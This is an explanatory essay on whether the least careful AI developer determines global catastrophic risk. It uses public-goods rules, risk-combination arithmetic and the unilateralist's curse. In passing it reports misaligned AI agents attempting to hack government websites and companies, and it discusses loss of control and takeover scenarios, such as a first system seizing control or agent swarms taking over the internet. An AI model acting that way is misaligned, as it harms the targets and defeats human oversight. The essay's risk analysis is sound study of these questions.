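# Does the least careful AI developer set the risk for everyone?

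## What does it mean to say that the least careful developer sets the risk?

Many people who work on AI safety argue that the danger from advanced AI depends much more on the most reckless organisation able to build a dangerous system than on the average or the best one. The reasoning comes from the economics of public goods, which studies benefits such as flood protection that nobody can keep to themselves. A leading AI company uses the argument to explain why it will not promise to stop alone, while critics of the whole industry use a version of it to demand that everyone stop.

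### Developers and catastrophes

A frontier developer is an organisation that trains AI models that are, or nearly are, the most capable of their day. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are the usual examples. Meta, xAI, the French company Mistral and the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba compete with them.

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divides the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks such as upheaval in the labour market. Malicious use, or misuse, is when a person uses a working system to do harm, for instance to design a biological weapon. The malfunction that matters most here is misalignment, in which a system pursues aims its developer did not intend. Misalignment can lead to loss of control, which *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) describes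 as cases where AI systems operate outside effective control and regaining control is very difficult or impossible.

In this debate, a "catastrophe" is far worse than an offensive chatbot or a leaked customer database. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which sets out how the company handles the most serious dangers, uses the word only for harms on the scale of existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems.

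One system could do such harm far from the people who built it. Software is easy to copy, and AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) can act on any computer they can reach. According to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), misaligned agents have already tried to hack government websites and outside companies. Those attempts were nowhere near catastrophic, but their targets had no part in building the agents. Misuse can also harm people who have no connection to the developer. Anthropic's policy covers AI systems that could stand in for the few experts able to design new biological weapons, with consequences comparable to those of COVID-19 or worse. An epidemic would spread beyond the customers of the company whose model helped to start it. In a 2024 statement reprinted in Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, a group of AI scientists meeting in Venice warned that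 loss of control or malicious use could bring "catastrophic outcomes for all of humanity".

### The argument in premises

Written out, the argument runs like this:

1. Several organisations can build a dangerously capable AI system, or soon will be able to.
2. If one of these systems causes a catastrophe, the harm falls on everyone.
3. Care that one developer takes with its own system does not cancel the carelessness of another.
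4. Developers differ a good deal in how careless they are.
5. So the danger to everyone depends mainly on the least careful developer.

A developer's carelessness here means the probability that its system causes a catastrophe, given that the developer builds a dangerously capable one. A system is dangerously capable if it could cause a catastrophe when misaligned or misused. An organisation with terrible habits but no prospect of building such a system may be very careless in this sense and still add nothing to the danger. Attitude doesn't count, so a sincere team with poor methods can be more careless than a cynical team with good ones. Nobody can observe the probability directly, and what companies publish about their safety practice is only an indirect sign of it.

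The premise about several organisations depends on how fast abilities spread. The AI Safety Fundamentals team give an early example in their introduction to the governance problem. About a year after OpenAI announced GPT-3, then the largest language model, researchers at Huawei released one of similar size, and within roughly another half year about six developers had done so. The team acknowledge that similar size did not guarantee similar performance, but OpenAI's lead was short.

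It is close to common sense that one developer's care does not cancel another's carelessness. OpenAI, for example, has a safety framework, a published policy on which capabilities trigger which tests and safeguards. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (2025) points out that even if OpenAI dealt with every risk from its own systems, other actors might still deploy dangerous ones.

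The easiest evidence to find that developers differ is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which graded nine companies' safety frameworks from B- to F. The seven outside reviewers worked largely from public policies, research, reporting and company disclosures, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), and four of the companies never answered the institute's survey. The grades show that visible practice differs, but not whether an F company is twice as likely as a B- company to cause a catastrophe, fifty times as likely, or no more likely.

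The size of that difference matters because the argument about the least careful developer has most force in a middle range, where a careful team would probably succeed and a careless one might well fail. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two prominent critics of AI development, hold the bleakest version of the view that one builder is enough. In a passage that Lawfare quotes, they write that if "any company or group, anywhere on the planet" builds superintelligence with present techniques, everyone will die. In *Won’t the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent*, a page on their website, they add that they do not think any team could now build a superintelligence without causing a catastrophe. On that view, the chance of catastrophe is close to 100% whoever the developer is, so ranking developers by carelessness is nearly pointless.

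### Hirshleifer's island

Even if we grant all four premises, the conclusion follows only if the developers' separate efforts combine in a particular way, which economists call the weakest-link rule. Under this rule, the safety of all equals the lowest level of care taken by anyone. In 1983 Jack Hirshleifer illustrated it with Anarchia, an imaginary low-lying island where each inhabitant owns a piece of land and builds the dike along its stretch of coast. *Flooding and the weak link game* (2012) gives a simple version with four owners. If one builds a low dike, the sea comes in there and floods the whole island, however high the other three have built theirs.

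Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, uses a city wall to set this rule beside two others. If the strength of a single wall depends on all the work that its builders put in, their efforts add up, and the sum rule applies. If the city has several walls and only the highest one matters, the best-shot rule applies: the safety of all equals the highest level of protection supplied by anyone. Suppose four people contribute 4, 3, 3 and 1 units of effort. Everything then depends on the rule:

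| Rule | Protection for all | If the largest contributor adds 1 | If the smallest contributor adds 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 11 | 12 | 12 |
| Weakest link (minimum) | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Best shot (maximum) | 4 | 5 | 4 |

Extra effort from the most careful contributor is wasted under the weakest-link rule, but it is the only effort that counts under the best-shot rule. Someone who says that the least careful developer sets the risk is claiming, usually implicitly, that AI follows the weakest-link rule.

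There is plenty of room between the rules. Hirshleifer (1985), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, a correction to the original article, ranked the contributions from smallest to largest and gave each a weight:

X = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Here X is the protection that everyone gets, x₁ is the smallest contribution and w₁ is its weight. The formula gives the sum rule if every weight is 1, and the weakest-link rule if w₁ is 1 and the rest are 0. With four contributors and weights of 1, ½, ¼ and ⅛, a little more effort from the least careful adds eight times as much protection as the same effort from the most careful, but everyone's effort still adds some. Arce and Sandler (2001), in *Transnational public goods*, call the softened versions "weaker-link" and "better-shot" and find them common in dealings between nations, including disease control and defence against computer viruses.

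AI safety is probably a mixture too. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) assigns different parts of it to different rules. Common standards for testing need contributions from many parties. A breakthrough in proving that software behaves as intended would be a best shot, since one team could find it and everyone could use it. The weakest-link rule applies to development itself, because unsafe work in any one place could create risks for everyone, much as a disease outbreak in one country can spread to the rest. The premise that care does not cancel carelessness therefore needs qualifying. A careful developer's precautions with its own model do not reduce the risk from a rival's model, but a safety method that it discovers and shares, or a defence that it builds for others, might reduce that risk a great deal.

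In *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods*, Brooks points out that an owner in the island story could build a dike all the way round their own land. On a square island split between two people, that takes three lengths of dike instead of two, and the owner then stays dry whatever the neighbour does. So the weakest-link rule applies only when others can't practically protect themselves from the harm a careless neighbour causes. Much of the harm that AI products do today doesn't meet this condition, since people can avoid a bad product by not using it. An engineered pandemic, or an AI system that spreads across the internet and resists removal, comes much closer to meeting it. How much closer depends on defences such as vaccines and secure software, which may themselves improve with AI.

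The analogy is also imperfect because carelessness only makes a catastrophe more likely. Once the lowest dike on Anarchia is under water, the height of the others no longer matters. But if one developer has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, a second developer's 5% chance still adds to the total risk, because the second may cause one even if the first does not. The weakest-link rule can therefore only approximate the total risk.

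Some dangers are no single developer's fault. Several AI systems, each safe on its own, might fail together because they share components or interact badly, and ranking developers by carelessness would not reveal this problem. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), a review of research on AI safety and AI ethics, identifies only six papers that connect the two fields on it.

### Three claims that people run together

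So far the argument has been about how risks combine. In conversation, people who say that the least careful developer sets the risk often mean two other things as well. The first is that there is a race to the bottom, in which careless developers make careful ones less careful because a company that spends time on safety fears losing to one that does not. The second is that somebody ought to do something specific about the careless developers. None of these three claims depends on the other two.

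The claim about combination does not depend on a race to the bottom. If three owners on Anarchia keep their dikes at four metres whatever the fourth one does, out of habit or because the law obliges them, the fourth owner's one-metre dike still lets the sea flood them all. In the same way, a careless AI developer could cause a catastrophe even if every rival kept its standards intact.

The behavioural claim can also be true where the weakest-link rule is false, because competition can make companies less careful even when each company's failures hurt mainly its own customers. Yudkowsky and Soares cite Boeing, whose managers knew of flaws in a flight control system on the 737 MAX and played them down. Two crashes killed 346 people. Yudkowsky and Soares attribute the corner-cutting to pressure to get products to market more cheaply and sooner than competitors. But the crashes did not make passengers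 on other aircraft less safe.

A person can favour a minimum standard, a level of care that every large developer must meet, without believing either of the two factual claims. The AI Safety Fundamentals team give one reason: a developer that cuts corners keeps the gains from being early but bears only a small part of the risk it adds for the world. That would justify rules even if all developers were equally careless and none of them influenced the others. Someone can also accept both factual claims and still not know what to do. The team list half a dozen responses, including slowing the spread of dangerous capabilities, deterring reckless deployment, sharing the benefits of AI so that coming second hurts less, and speeding up safety research. These responses can conflict, and they would cost different people money.

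Researchers disagree along the same lines. Most of the papers on racing that *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* covers agree that competition undermines precautions, but they disagree about whether cooperation between developers and states could be made credible and enforceable. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) favours coalitions over single companies or countries, arguing that the risks are global. That argument supports joint action in general, but it does not settle whether a coalition should concentrate on its most careless member, a careless outsider or a shared stock of safety research.

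### One sentence from Anthropic

Anthropic's policy contains all three claims within a few lines. The company writes that the overall level of catastrophic risk depends on the actions of several developers. This is a mild claim about combination, since it fits both the sum rule and the weakest-link rule. Anthropic then imagines that one developer pauses to put safety measures in place while others press on without strong ones. It writes that "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and that the more careful companies could no longer study how to make AI safe. It concludes that it cannot commit to following its own recommendations for the industry unilaterally, which is a change from its earlier policy. This decision is an example of the behavioural claim, since a company that wants to be careful is promising less because others may be careless.

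The quoted words are about pace as well as risk, and different companies can set each. A developer sets the pace when its progress determines how soon dangerous capabilities arrive, and so how long everyone else has to prepare. It sets the risk when its system is the one most likely to cause a catastrophe. A fast, careful leader could set the pace while a slower, careless follower created most of the risk. Careless developers can set the pace only if they are near the front, or get there soon after the careful ones stop. A careful developer that paused for a year would lose half its lead if its nearest careless rival were two years behind, but would be overtaken if that rival were two months behind.

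Anthropic says the situation it describes has not yet arisen, but thinks it likely enough to prepare for. The company also has an interest in the conclusion, which leaves it free to keep building. But it draws a second conclusion from the same reasoning that would bind Anthropic too: outside bodies should decide which frontier developers must make a case that their systems are safe, and whether that case is good enough.

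## When does the riskiest developer account for most of the total risk?

How well the weakest-link rule approximates the total risk depends on how many developers there are, how much they differ, and how likely each is to get far enough to do harm. Two numbers describe each developer. One is q, its chance of reaching dangerous capability. The other is its carelessness, p, the chance that its system causes a catastrophe if it gets there. The chance that this developer causes a catastrophe is then q × p, and the chance that it doesn't is 1 − qp. The world avoids a catastrophe only if every developer does, so with n developers the total risk is

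R = 1 − (1 − q₁p₁)(1 − q₂p₂) … (1 − qₙpₙ)

This assumes that failures are independent, meaning that one developer's failure doesn't change the probability that the others fail. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) uses the same kind of product as the base case in a model of competing AI developers. None of the developers in that model can drop out, so every q is effectively 1.

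### Four careful developers and a careless one

Suppose five developers are certain to reach dangerous capability, so q is 1 for each. Four have a carelessness of 1% and the fifth has 20%. The total risk is 1 − 0.99⁴ × 0.8, or 23.2%. If all four careful developers halve their risk, the total falls to 21.6%. If only the careless one halves its risk, the total falls to 13.5%, so an inspector with time to visit only one of the five companies should visit that one.

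The weakest-link rule would lead to the same advice, but under that rule extra care by the other four developers would make no difference. Here it reduces the total risk nearly as much, point for point, as extra care by the careless developer. Cutting the careless developer's risk by one percentage point lowers the total by 0.96 points, while cutting a careful developer's risk by one point, to zero, lowers it by 0.78 points. Small independent risks nearly add up, as under the sum rule. The careless developer accounts for most of the total because its risk is 20%, compared with 1% for each of the others.

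Adam Elga makes a similar calculation for existential risks in general when discussing experiments he ran with Jian-Qiao Zhu and Thomas Griffiths. If we have a 90% chance of surviving one danger and a 99% chance of surviving another, a small improvement in the worse chance is worth 10% more than an equal improvement in the better one. The difference grows when survival is unlikely. If the chances are 4% and 40%, raising the first to 9% gives us a 3.6% chance of surviving both dangers, while doubling the second to 80% gives us only 3.2%. Participants in the experiments divided a fixed budget among several such dangers, and on average they spread it too evenly, giving too little to the worst.

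The product formula approaches the weakest-link rule when one developer is almost sure to fail. If the fifth developer's risk is 90% instead of 20%, halving the risk of each of the other four lowers the total only from 90.4% to 90.2%.

### Many developers, or a careless one that never gets there

Forty developers at 1% each have a combined risk of 33.1%. Adding the developer at 20% raises the total to 46.5%. That developer is still the riskiest, but most of the total risk now comes from the forty more careful ones.

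We can measure each developer's share of the total risk by converting its risk r into a cumulative hazard, −ln(1 − r), because independent hazards add exactly. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models competing AI labs this way, adding their hazards together and assuming that a catastrophe at any one lab destroys what all of them have at stake. A 20% risk is a hazard of 0.223 and a 1% risk is a hazard of 0.010, so one developer at 20% adds about as much hazard as 22 developers at 1%. That developer accounts for 85% of the total hazard when there are four others at 1%, but 36% when there are forty.

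Extra developers might also affect each other's behaviour. In the main version of the model, Gan holds the industry's total hazard fixed at any given speed of research and divides it among the labs to isolate their incentives. In another version, each lab adds its own fixed hazard. Labs may then slow down as rivals join, but total risk still rose with the number of labs in the cases Gan calculated, which ranged from one lab to five.

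A larger group of developers is also more likely to include someone very careless. If one developer in ten is reckless, the chance of having at least one reckless developer is 41% in a group of five and 88% in a group of twenty. Under the weakest-link rule, reliability depends on the worst contributor, who tends to be worse in a larger group, so Varian finds that systems become less reliable as the number of contributors grows. The total risk can therefore rise with the number of developers even when a single developer accounts for nearly all of it.

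The examples so far assume that every developer is certain to reach dangerous capability. If the careless one has only a 5% chance of doing so, its contribution is 5% of 20%, or 1%, which is no more than that of any careful rival, and the total for all five is 4.9%. The riskiest developer is therefore the one with the highest q × p, the chance of reaching dangerous capability multiplied by carelessness. A leading company with a 90% chance of reaching dangerous capability and a carelessness of 3% contributes 2.7%, which is more than the 2% from a struggling rival with a 10% chance and a carelessness of 20%. If the careless developers are mostly the incapable ones, the argument about the least careful developer is much weaker.

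The value of q depends on how long the danger lasts. AI Safety Fundamentals suggests that the risk may fall soon after somebody learns to build powerful AI safely, partly because safe AI may make humanity more resilient. A careless developer three years behind the leader would matter little if the dangerous period lasted one year, but a great deal if it lasted ten. Joe Carlsmith, in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), expects that once some developers can build such systems, a growing number around the world will be able to, unless somebody actively prevents it. A longer dangerous period therefore increases both the number of developers and each laggard's q.

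### Fifty releases or two

A developer's total risk depends partly on how often it takes the risk, which the single number p does not show. Suppose a careful developer makes fifty major releases, each with an independent 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe, and a careless one makes two, each with a 2% chance. The careful developer is twenty times safer per release, yet its overall risk is 4.9% and the careless developer's is 4.0%. Carlsmith makes the general point that one decision to deploy may add little danger, but small risks accumulate over time and across many actors. Risk also depends on how long a system stays in use. Gan distinguishes the danger of keeping a system of a given ability in use, which accumulates every month, from the danger of training a stronger one whose properties nobody knows yet. A developer that stops improving its model avoids only the second danger.

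According to *Against racing to AGI* (2025), advanced AI brings several independent risks of catastrophe, so aligning the systems would not be enough. People might prevent catastrophic misuse for some time but suffer it later, when the technology, institutions or people involved have changed. A developer could also guard carefully against misalignment yet let anybody download its model, which would make it the most careful of the five about misalignment and perhaps the least careful about misuse.

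But the risk from repeated dangers doesn't always add up as if each were independent, because developers can react to a near miss. *Safety Cases* (2024), a paper on how developers might justify the claim that a system is safe, describes a developer that withdraws all its AI systems when it sees one make a competent attempt to cause a catastrophe, and restores them only after a new review. The risk is then roughly the chance that an attempt succeeds before the developer catches one.

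Two developers with identical models could pose very different risks if only one of them acts on warnings. Suppose that each attempt has a 10% chance of succeeding and that the developer catches every attempt that fails. Its risk is 10% if it withdraws the system for good after the first attempt it catches, but 88% if it carries on unchanged through twenty attempts. If a developer that caught an attempt told its rivals, their risks would fall too, so the failures of different developers would no longer be independent.

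### Nested failures

The risks from different developers may also not be independent because developers use similar methods. Nobody knows how difficult it will be to align a dangerously capable system, and Carlsmith names that shared difficulty as one source of correlation, because if alignment turns out to be easy, it will be easier for all of them.

However the risks are correlated, the total risk is at least the largest single risk and at most the sum of all the risks. With four developers at 1% and one at 20%, the total must be between 20% and 24%, so assuming independence makes little difference. With forty at 1% and one at 20%, it could be anywhere from 20% to 60%. Correlation therefore matters most when the smaller risks add up to a large amount, which is also when the riskiest developer seemed to account for less of the total.

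The total risk equals the riskiest developer's risk only if failures are nested, meaning that any problem that leads a careful developer to cause a catastrophe would also lead the careless one to cause one. In the five-developer example, the careless developer alone creates a 20% risk. Any risk above that comes from cases in which a careful developer causes a catastrophe and the careless one would not have.

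In a simple model, the difficulty of alignment is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 100, and a developer fails if the difficulty exceeds its standard of care. Four careful developers have a standard of 99, and a careless one has a standard of 80. At a difficulty of 85, only the careless developer fails, and at 99.5, all five do. Because the careless developer fails whenever a careful one does, the total risk is the same as its own risk, 20%. If the four careful developers raise their standard to 99.5, the total risk stays at 20%, but if the careless one raises its standard to 90, the total falls to 10%. The same would be true with forty careful developers. The weakest-link rule, under which the riskiest developer sets the total risk, is therefore a limiting case of how risks can combine.

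Real failures are unlikely to be perfectly nested, because each developer also faces risks that the others don't share. A thief might steal a model from a company with excellent researchers, or an engineer there might disable the wrong safeguard. Nesting also requires the careless developer to reach dangerous capability whenever a careful one would fail. That condition isn't met if a careful company is the first to train a new kind of system and loses control of it while the careless company is still two years behind.

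Developers may also be so alike that they hardly differ in carelessness. In *Homogeneity vs heterogeneity in AI takeoff scenarios*, Evan Hubinger considers a future in which most advanced AI systems are alike. Whether the first one is aligned would then largely determine, or at least closely track, whether the later ones are. In the extreme case, ten developers with a carelessness of 10% each would create a total risk of 10%, because they would all succeed or fail together. Neither the number of developers nor their ranking would matter, and it would be worth putting nearly all the effort into getting the first system right.

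### One winner or one protector

Under the winner-only rule, only the developer that finishes first can cause a catastrophe. The total risk is then an average of everyone's carelessness, in which each developer's chance w of finishing first is its weight:

R = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

If the five developers have equal chances of winning, the total risk is 4.8%, far below 23.2%, because only the winner's risk counts. The careless developer still contributes 4 of those 4.8 percentage points. If it had a 60% chance of winning and each rival had 10%, the total would rise to 12.4%. If its chance were only 5%, the total would be just under 2%, and the careful developers would account for nearly half of it.

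This rule holds only if the first dangerously capable system seizes control, or its owner uses it to stop everyone else, before a second such system arrives. A six-month lead is enough if such a takeover needs a few weeks, but not if it needs several years. Winning the market would not be enough. In Gan's model, labs compete for a single commercial prize, but a catastrophe can begin at any of them, including the ones that lose.

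The choice of rule can change which policy works best in a model. Jensen and colleagues considered two competing developers that disagree about how hard safety is to achieve, and asked which one a government should help with cheaper computing power if it wants to prevent disaster. If only the winner can cause a disaster and the disagreement is large enough, helping the developer that thinks safety is hard does more good than helping its rival. This result fails when each developer can cause a disaster independently. One likely reason is that a careless developer pushed into second place becomes harmless under the winner-only rule but can still cause a disaster under the product formula. Jensen and colleagues checked their results by computer for many sets of assumptions but did not prove them in general.

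The best-shot rule is the most optimistic of the four. Under this rule, the most careful developer's system protects everyone from the other developers' failures, so the total risk is only that developer's own 1%. This holds only if the protective system exists before a careless rival's system can do irreversible harm, it is strong enough to stop that system wherever it appears, and enough people are willing to use it.

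| Rule | What must be true | Total risk | If the four careful developers halve their risk | If the careless one halves its risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent failures | Each developer can cause a catastrophe, for its own reasons | 23.2% | 21.6% | 13.5% |
| Weakest link | Failures are nested | 20% | 20% | 10% |
| Winner only, equal chances | Takeover is faster than the runner-up | 4.8% | 4.4% | 2.8% |
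| Best shot | One developer's protection covers everyone | 1% | 0.5% | 1% |

A defence that falls short of this can lower the total risk while the least careful developer still accounts for most of it. If better vaccines and more secure software stop nine out of ten catastrophes, whichever developer's system would have caused them, the risk from each of the four careful developers falls from 1% to 0.1%, and the risk from the careless one falls from 20% to 2%. Assuming independence, the total falls from 23.2% to 2.4%, but the careless developer still accounts for more than four-fifths of the remaining risk. Ben Garfinkel argued in a 2023 talk, which Alexander Saeri summarised in *Catastrophic Risks from Unsafe AI*, that society has less need to constrain developers tightly when safety knowledge and defences are well advanced, and may need tighter constraints when they lag behind.

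### When every developer is dangerous

Ranking developers by risk is of little use if all of them are likely to fail, as Yudkowsky and Soares expect. Suppose four developers each have an 80% chance of failing and a fifth has a 95% chance. If failures are independent, the chance that at least one developer fails is 99.99%. Lowering the fifth developer's risk to 80% only reduces the total to 99.97%.

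The same problem appears in a weaker form at lower levels of risk. In Gan's high-risk scenario, three equal labs developing at full speed face a combined 75% chance of catastrophe, which implies a risk of about 37% for each lab. The 75% figure comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, and Gan treats it as the top of a range, not as an estimate. If one lab became perfectly safe and nothing else changed, the total would still be 60%, and if two did, it would be 37%. Because the labs are equally risky, a policy aimed at the worst one has no obvious target. Having fewer labs would help, and so would a safety method that all three could use.

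Garfinkel's talk described three scenarios. Catastrophe is almost certain in a "shipwreck" scenario and almost impossible in a "bumper" scenario, named after the barriers that keep bowling balls out of the gutter. In a "tightrope" scenario, people can avoid catastrophe if they act well. Garfinkel advised concentrating on the tightrope even if it is unlikely, because it is the only scenario in which action changes the result. But the number of developers can turn one scenario into another. A single developer with a 10% risk of causing a catastrophe is in a tightrope scenario. If thirty developers each run that risk independently, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 96%, which is close to a shipwreck, even though none of them is more careless than the single developer.

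### Conditions for the claim

The claim that the least careful developer sets the risk is

- exactly true if failures are nested, and the least careful developer reaches dangerous capability in every case where a more careful one would fail;
- roughly true if failures are independent and small but the least careful developer's q × p is much larger than everyone else's put together, or if only the winner matters and the same holds for its w × p;
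- false if many fairly careful developers together outweigh it, if it is unlikely to reach dangerous capability in time, if a careful developer can protect everyone from it, or if all developers are so dangerous that any of them would probably be enough.

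## Why might the developer that goes ahead be the one that underestimates the danger?

Suppose several organisations must each judge whether a new kind of system is safe enough to release, and any of them can release it without the others' consent. Most may correctly judge that it is too dangerous. The release then comes from whichever organisation most underestimates the danger.

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) calls this the unilateralist's curse. In one of its examples, any of the world's twenty most technologically advanced nations could cool the planet by releasing sulphate particles into the air. Nineteen decide against it, but the twentieth estimates that it would do more good than harm, and the temperature falls for everybody. The idea comes from the "winner's curse" in auctions, where the winner may have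 paid too much, since all the other bidders thought the item was worth less (Armstrong, 2016, *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*).

### The most optimistic error decides

In the model, all the actors want what is best for everyone. A step has a true value V for everyone, which is negative if the step would do more harm than good, but nobody knows V. Each actor's estimate is V plus a random error d, and the actor takes the step if the estimate is above zero.

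If V is negative, an actor wrongly goes ahead when d is greater than −V, because the error then lifts its estimate above zero. If F(x) is the chance that an error is no larger than x, the chance m that a particular actor makes this mistake is

m = 1 − F(−V)

With n actors whose errors are independent, the chance that at least one makes it is

1 − (1 − m)ⁿ

This formula has the same form as the one for total risk, but it gives the chance of a bad decision, which may or may not end in a catastrophe. If each of ten developers has a 10% chance of wrongly judging a system safe, the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 65%. If each has a 1% chance, it is about 10%. Keeping it below 5% would require each developer to be wrong no more than about 0.5% of the time. An error rate that looks tolerable in one company may therefore be far too high when ten companies are making the same judgment.

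Bostrom and colleagues mostly assume that errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. When V is −1, a single actor wrongly goes ahead 16% of the time. With four actors, at least one does so about 50% of the time, and with ten, 82%. When V is −2, the figure for ten actors is only 21%. The curse is therefore strongest when the harm is small compared with the typical error in estimating it. It can also apply to catastrophes, because even an enormous expected harm can be small compared with that error if estimates of it are unreliable enough.

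The errors in this model are as likely to be too high as too low, so the average of many estimates tends to be close to the truth. But the outcome depends on the highest estimate, which tends to be further off in larger groups. On average, it is 1.2 standard deviations too high among five actors and 1.5 among ten.

The curse is milder when somebody can undo the step. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but it can't recall one that people have already downloaded.

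In the model, the value of a step also doesn't depend on who takes it. That is roughly true of publishing a dangerous method, which anyone can then use. It is less true of training a powerful system, because some teams may have better safeguards than others, and the decisive error may be that a developer is overconfident in its own. In both cases, a developer that underestimates the danger is likely to take too few precautions. The least careful developer may therefore have conscientious staff who sincerely want to protect the public.

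### Honest mistakes and indifference

Some developers might instead understand the danger but discount it because most of the harm would fall on other people. Suppose a release would bring benefits worth 2 and expected harm worth 3, for a net value of −1, and that estimates of the harm have a standard error of 1. A developer that counts all the harm goes ahead 16% of the time, compared with 84% for one that counts only half of it. If both knew the exact harm, only the second would go ahead.

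Better evidence can stop a developer that is honestly mistaken about the danger, but an indifferent one needs an incentive, such as a fine or liability for the damage. Outsiders will often find it hard to tell which kind they are dealing with. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) retells a New Yorker story about Page Hedley, a policy adviser at OpenAI in 2017, who proposed a coalition of AI labs to avert an arms race. Hedley recalled that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, kept asking how the company could raise more money and win. Someone who didn't care about the danger might respond like that, but so might someone who thought the danger was small or that the world would be safer if OpenAI won.

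Self-interest can also distort an honest estimate. A company with billions of dollars at stake may accept reassuring evidence too readily. If every company does so, their errors no longer average out, and the chance that one of them wrongly goes ahead is higher than in the model.

People on each side of the argument suspect the other of this kind of bias, or worse. *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’* (Hong, 2026) reports that Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, has suggested that AI leaders who warn of disaster have ulterior motives. Alexander replies that researchers outside the companies are just as worried, and that Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, was discussing the danger in 2013, before Anthropic or OpenAI existed. That is good evidence that Amodei's worry is sincere, but it doesn't show whether the people who aren't worried are sincere too.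 Huang has a financial interest in dismissing the warnings, because a slowdown would reduce Nvidia's chip sales.

### From 0% to 99.99%

Published estimates of the danger range from 0% to nearly 100%. Huang put the chance that AI will end the world by 2030 at 0%, according to *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI doomsday fears* (Revell, 2026). *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) reports that Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety scientist, puts the chance of doom at 99.99%. Elon Musk has said about 20%, Amodei 10% to 25%, and Geoffrey Hinton, one of the inventors of deep learning, 10% to 20%. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and now runs an AI company, considers doom much less likely than a nuclear holocaust.

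Researchers who have worked at the leading companies disagree too. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) cites Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, who puts the risk of human extinction at about 50%. It also cites a report that Marcus Williams of OpenAI put it at 70% within three years without regulation or a coordinated slowdown. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024, gives about 80%, according to Alexander.

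People disagree partly because they are answering different questions. Huang's figure covers only the period up to 2030, Williams's depends on what governments and companies do, and Irving's has no stated time limit. Amodei's range, quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), is for something going "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization". His range includes harm that people and states cause with AI as well as failures of the AI itself.

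In a 2023 survey, 1,321 AI researchers all answered the same question about how likely AI was to cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The median estimate was 5% and the mean 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), so a minority must have given much higher numbers than the rest. Alexander reports that in a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers, more than half gave at least 10%. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher who took part in the 2023 survey and regretted it, told Scientific American that the scenarios were vague about what the AI could do and when (*AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*). That vagueness does make the figures less precise, but it can hardly explain all of the difference between Huang's and Yampolskiy's views.

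Hinton told CNN that anybody who gives such a probability is "really just making a wild guess". If so, the typical error is large, which makes the curse stronger. But we can't tell from the size of the errors which developer is mistaken, because the optimists may be right.

A person's estimate of the risk to the whole world also doesn't predict whether that person will build AI. Amodei accepts a risk of 10% to 25% and runs one of the leading companies, which is consistent if he thinks the world is safer with Anthropic at the frontier than without it. In that case, the curse depends on how developers judge the difference their own company makes, and no survey has measured how much their errors in that judgement vary.

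In September 2026, Amodei called for slower development and warned that without better safeguards, a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six months to a year, according to *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (ABC7 Los Angeles, 2026). Sam Altman of OpenAI also wanted a slower pace. But *AI leaders clash over safety fears* (Martindale, 2026) reported that Chinese authorities, the US president and Huang dismissed the fears, and that supporters of open-weight models, which anyone can download, were much less keen on slowing down. If only the worried developers slowed down, those still going at full speed would mostly be the ones with the lowest estimates of the danger.

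### Sharing, deferring and voting

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people acting for the common good should become less willing to take a step that any of them could take alone, by enough to cancel the unilateralist's curse.

Developers could begin by sharing their evidence and reasoning. Sharing is often expensive, though, and they may not know who the other developers are. The evidence may also be dangerous, for example if it explains how a model could help design a pathogen. And people who have seen all the same facts often still disagree.

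An actor can correct for the curse without talking to anyone, just as a sensible bidder offers less than an item seems to be worth. It asks whether the step would still look worthwhile if everyone else had judged it harmful, because if anyone else had not, they would take the step themselves. In a version of the model where V is equally likely to be positive or negative, a lone actor should go ahead if its estimate is above 0. With two actors, each should go ahead only if its estimate is above 0.54, and with four, only if it is above 1. A developer that did this would treat its rivals' restraint as evidence of danger, though rivals may hold back for other reasons, such as cost.

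The actors can also keep their own opinions and let the group decide, a policy that Bostrom and colleagues summarise as "comply in action, defy in thought". They might follow existing laws and customs, or hold a majority vote. If a vote is impractical, each can imagine how one would go. Even letting the tallest person decide would remove the curse, since the group would then be wrong only as often as that one person. The model gives these results for five actors:

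| How five actors decide | Harmful step (V = −1) goes ahead | Beneficial step (V = 1) goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Each follows its own estimate | 58% | more than 99.9% |
| Each acts only if its estimate is above 1 | 11% | 97% |
| One chosen actor decides | 16% | 84% |
| Majority vote | 3% | 97% |

The vote blocks nearly all the harmful steps and few of the good ones. But it works only if the developers who lose the vote obey it, and an indifferent developer has little reason to. National law has a similar limitation, because the country most optimistic about a step is the most likely to allow it.

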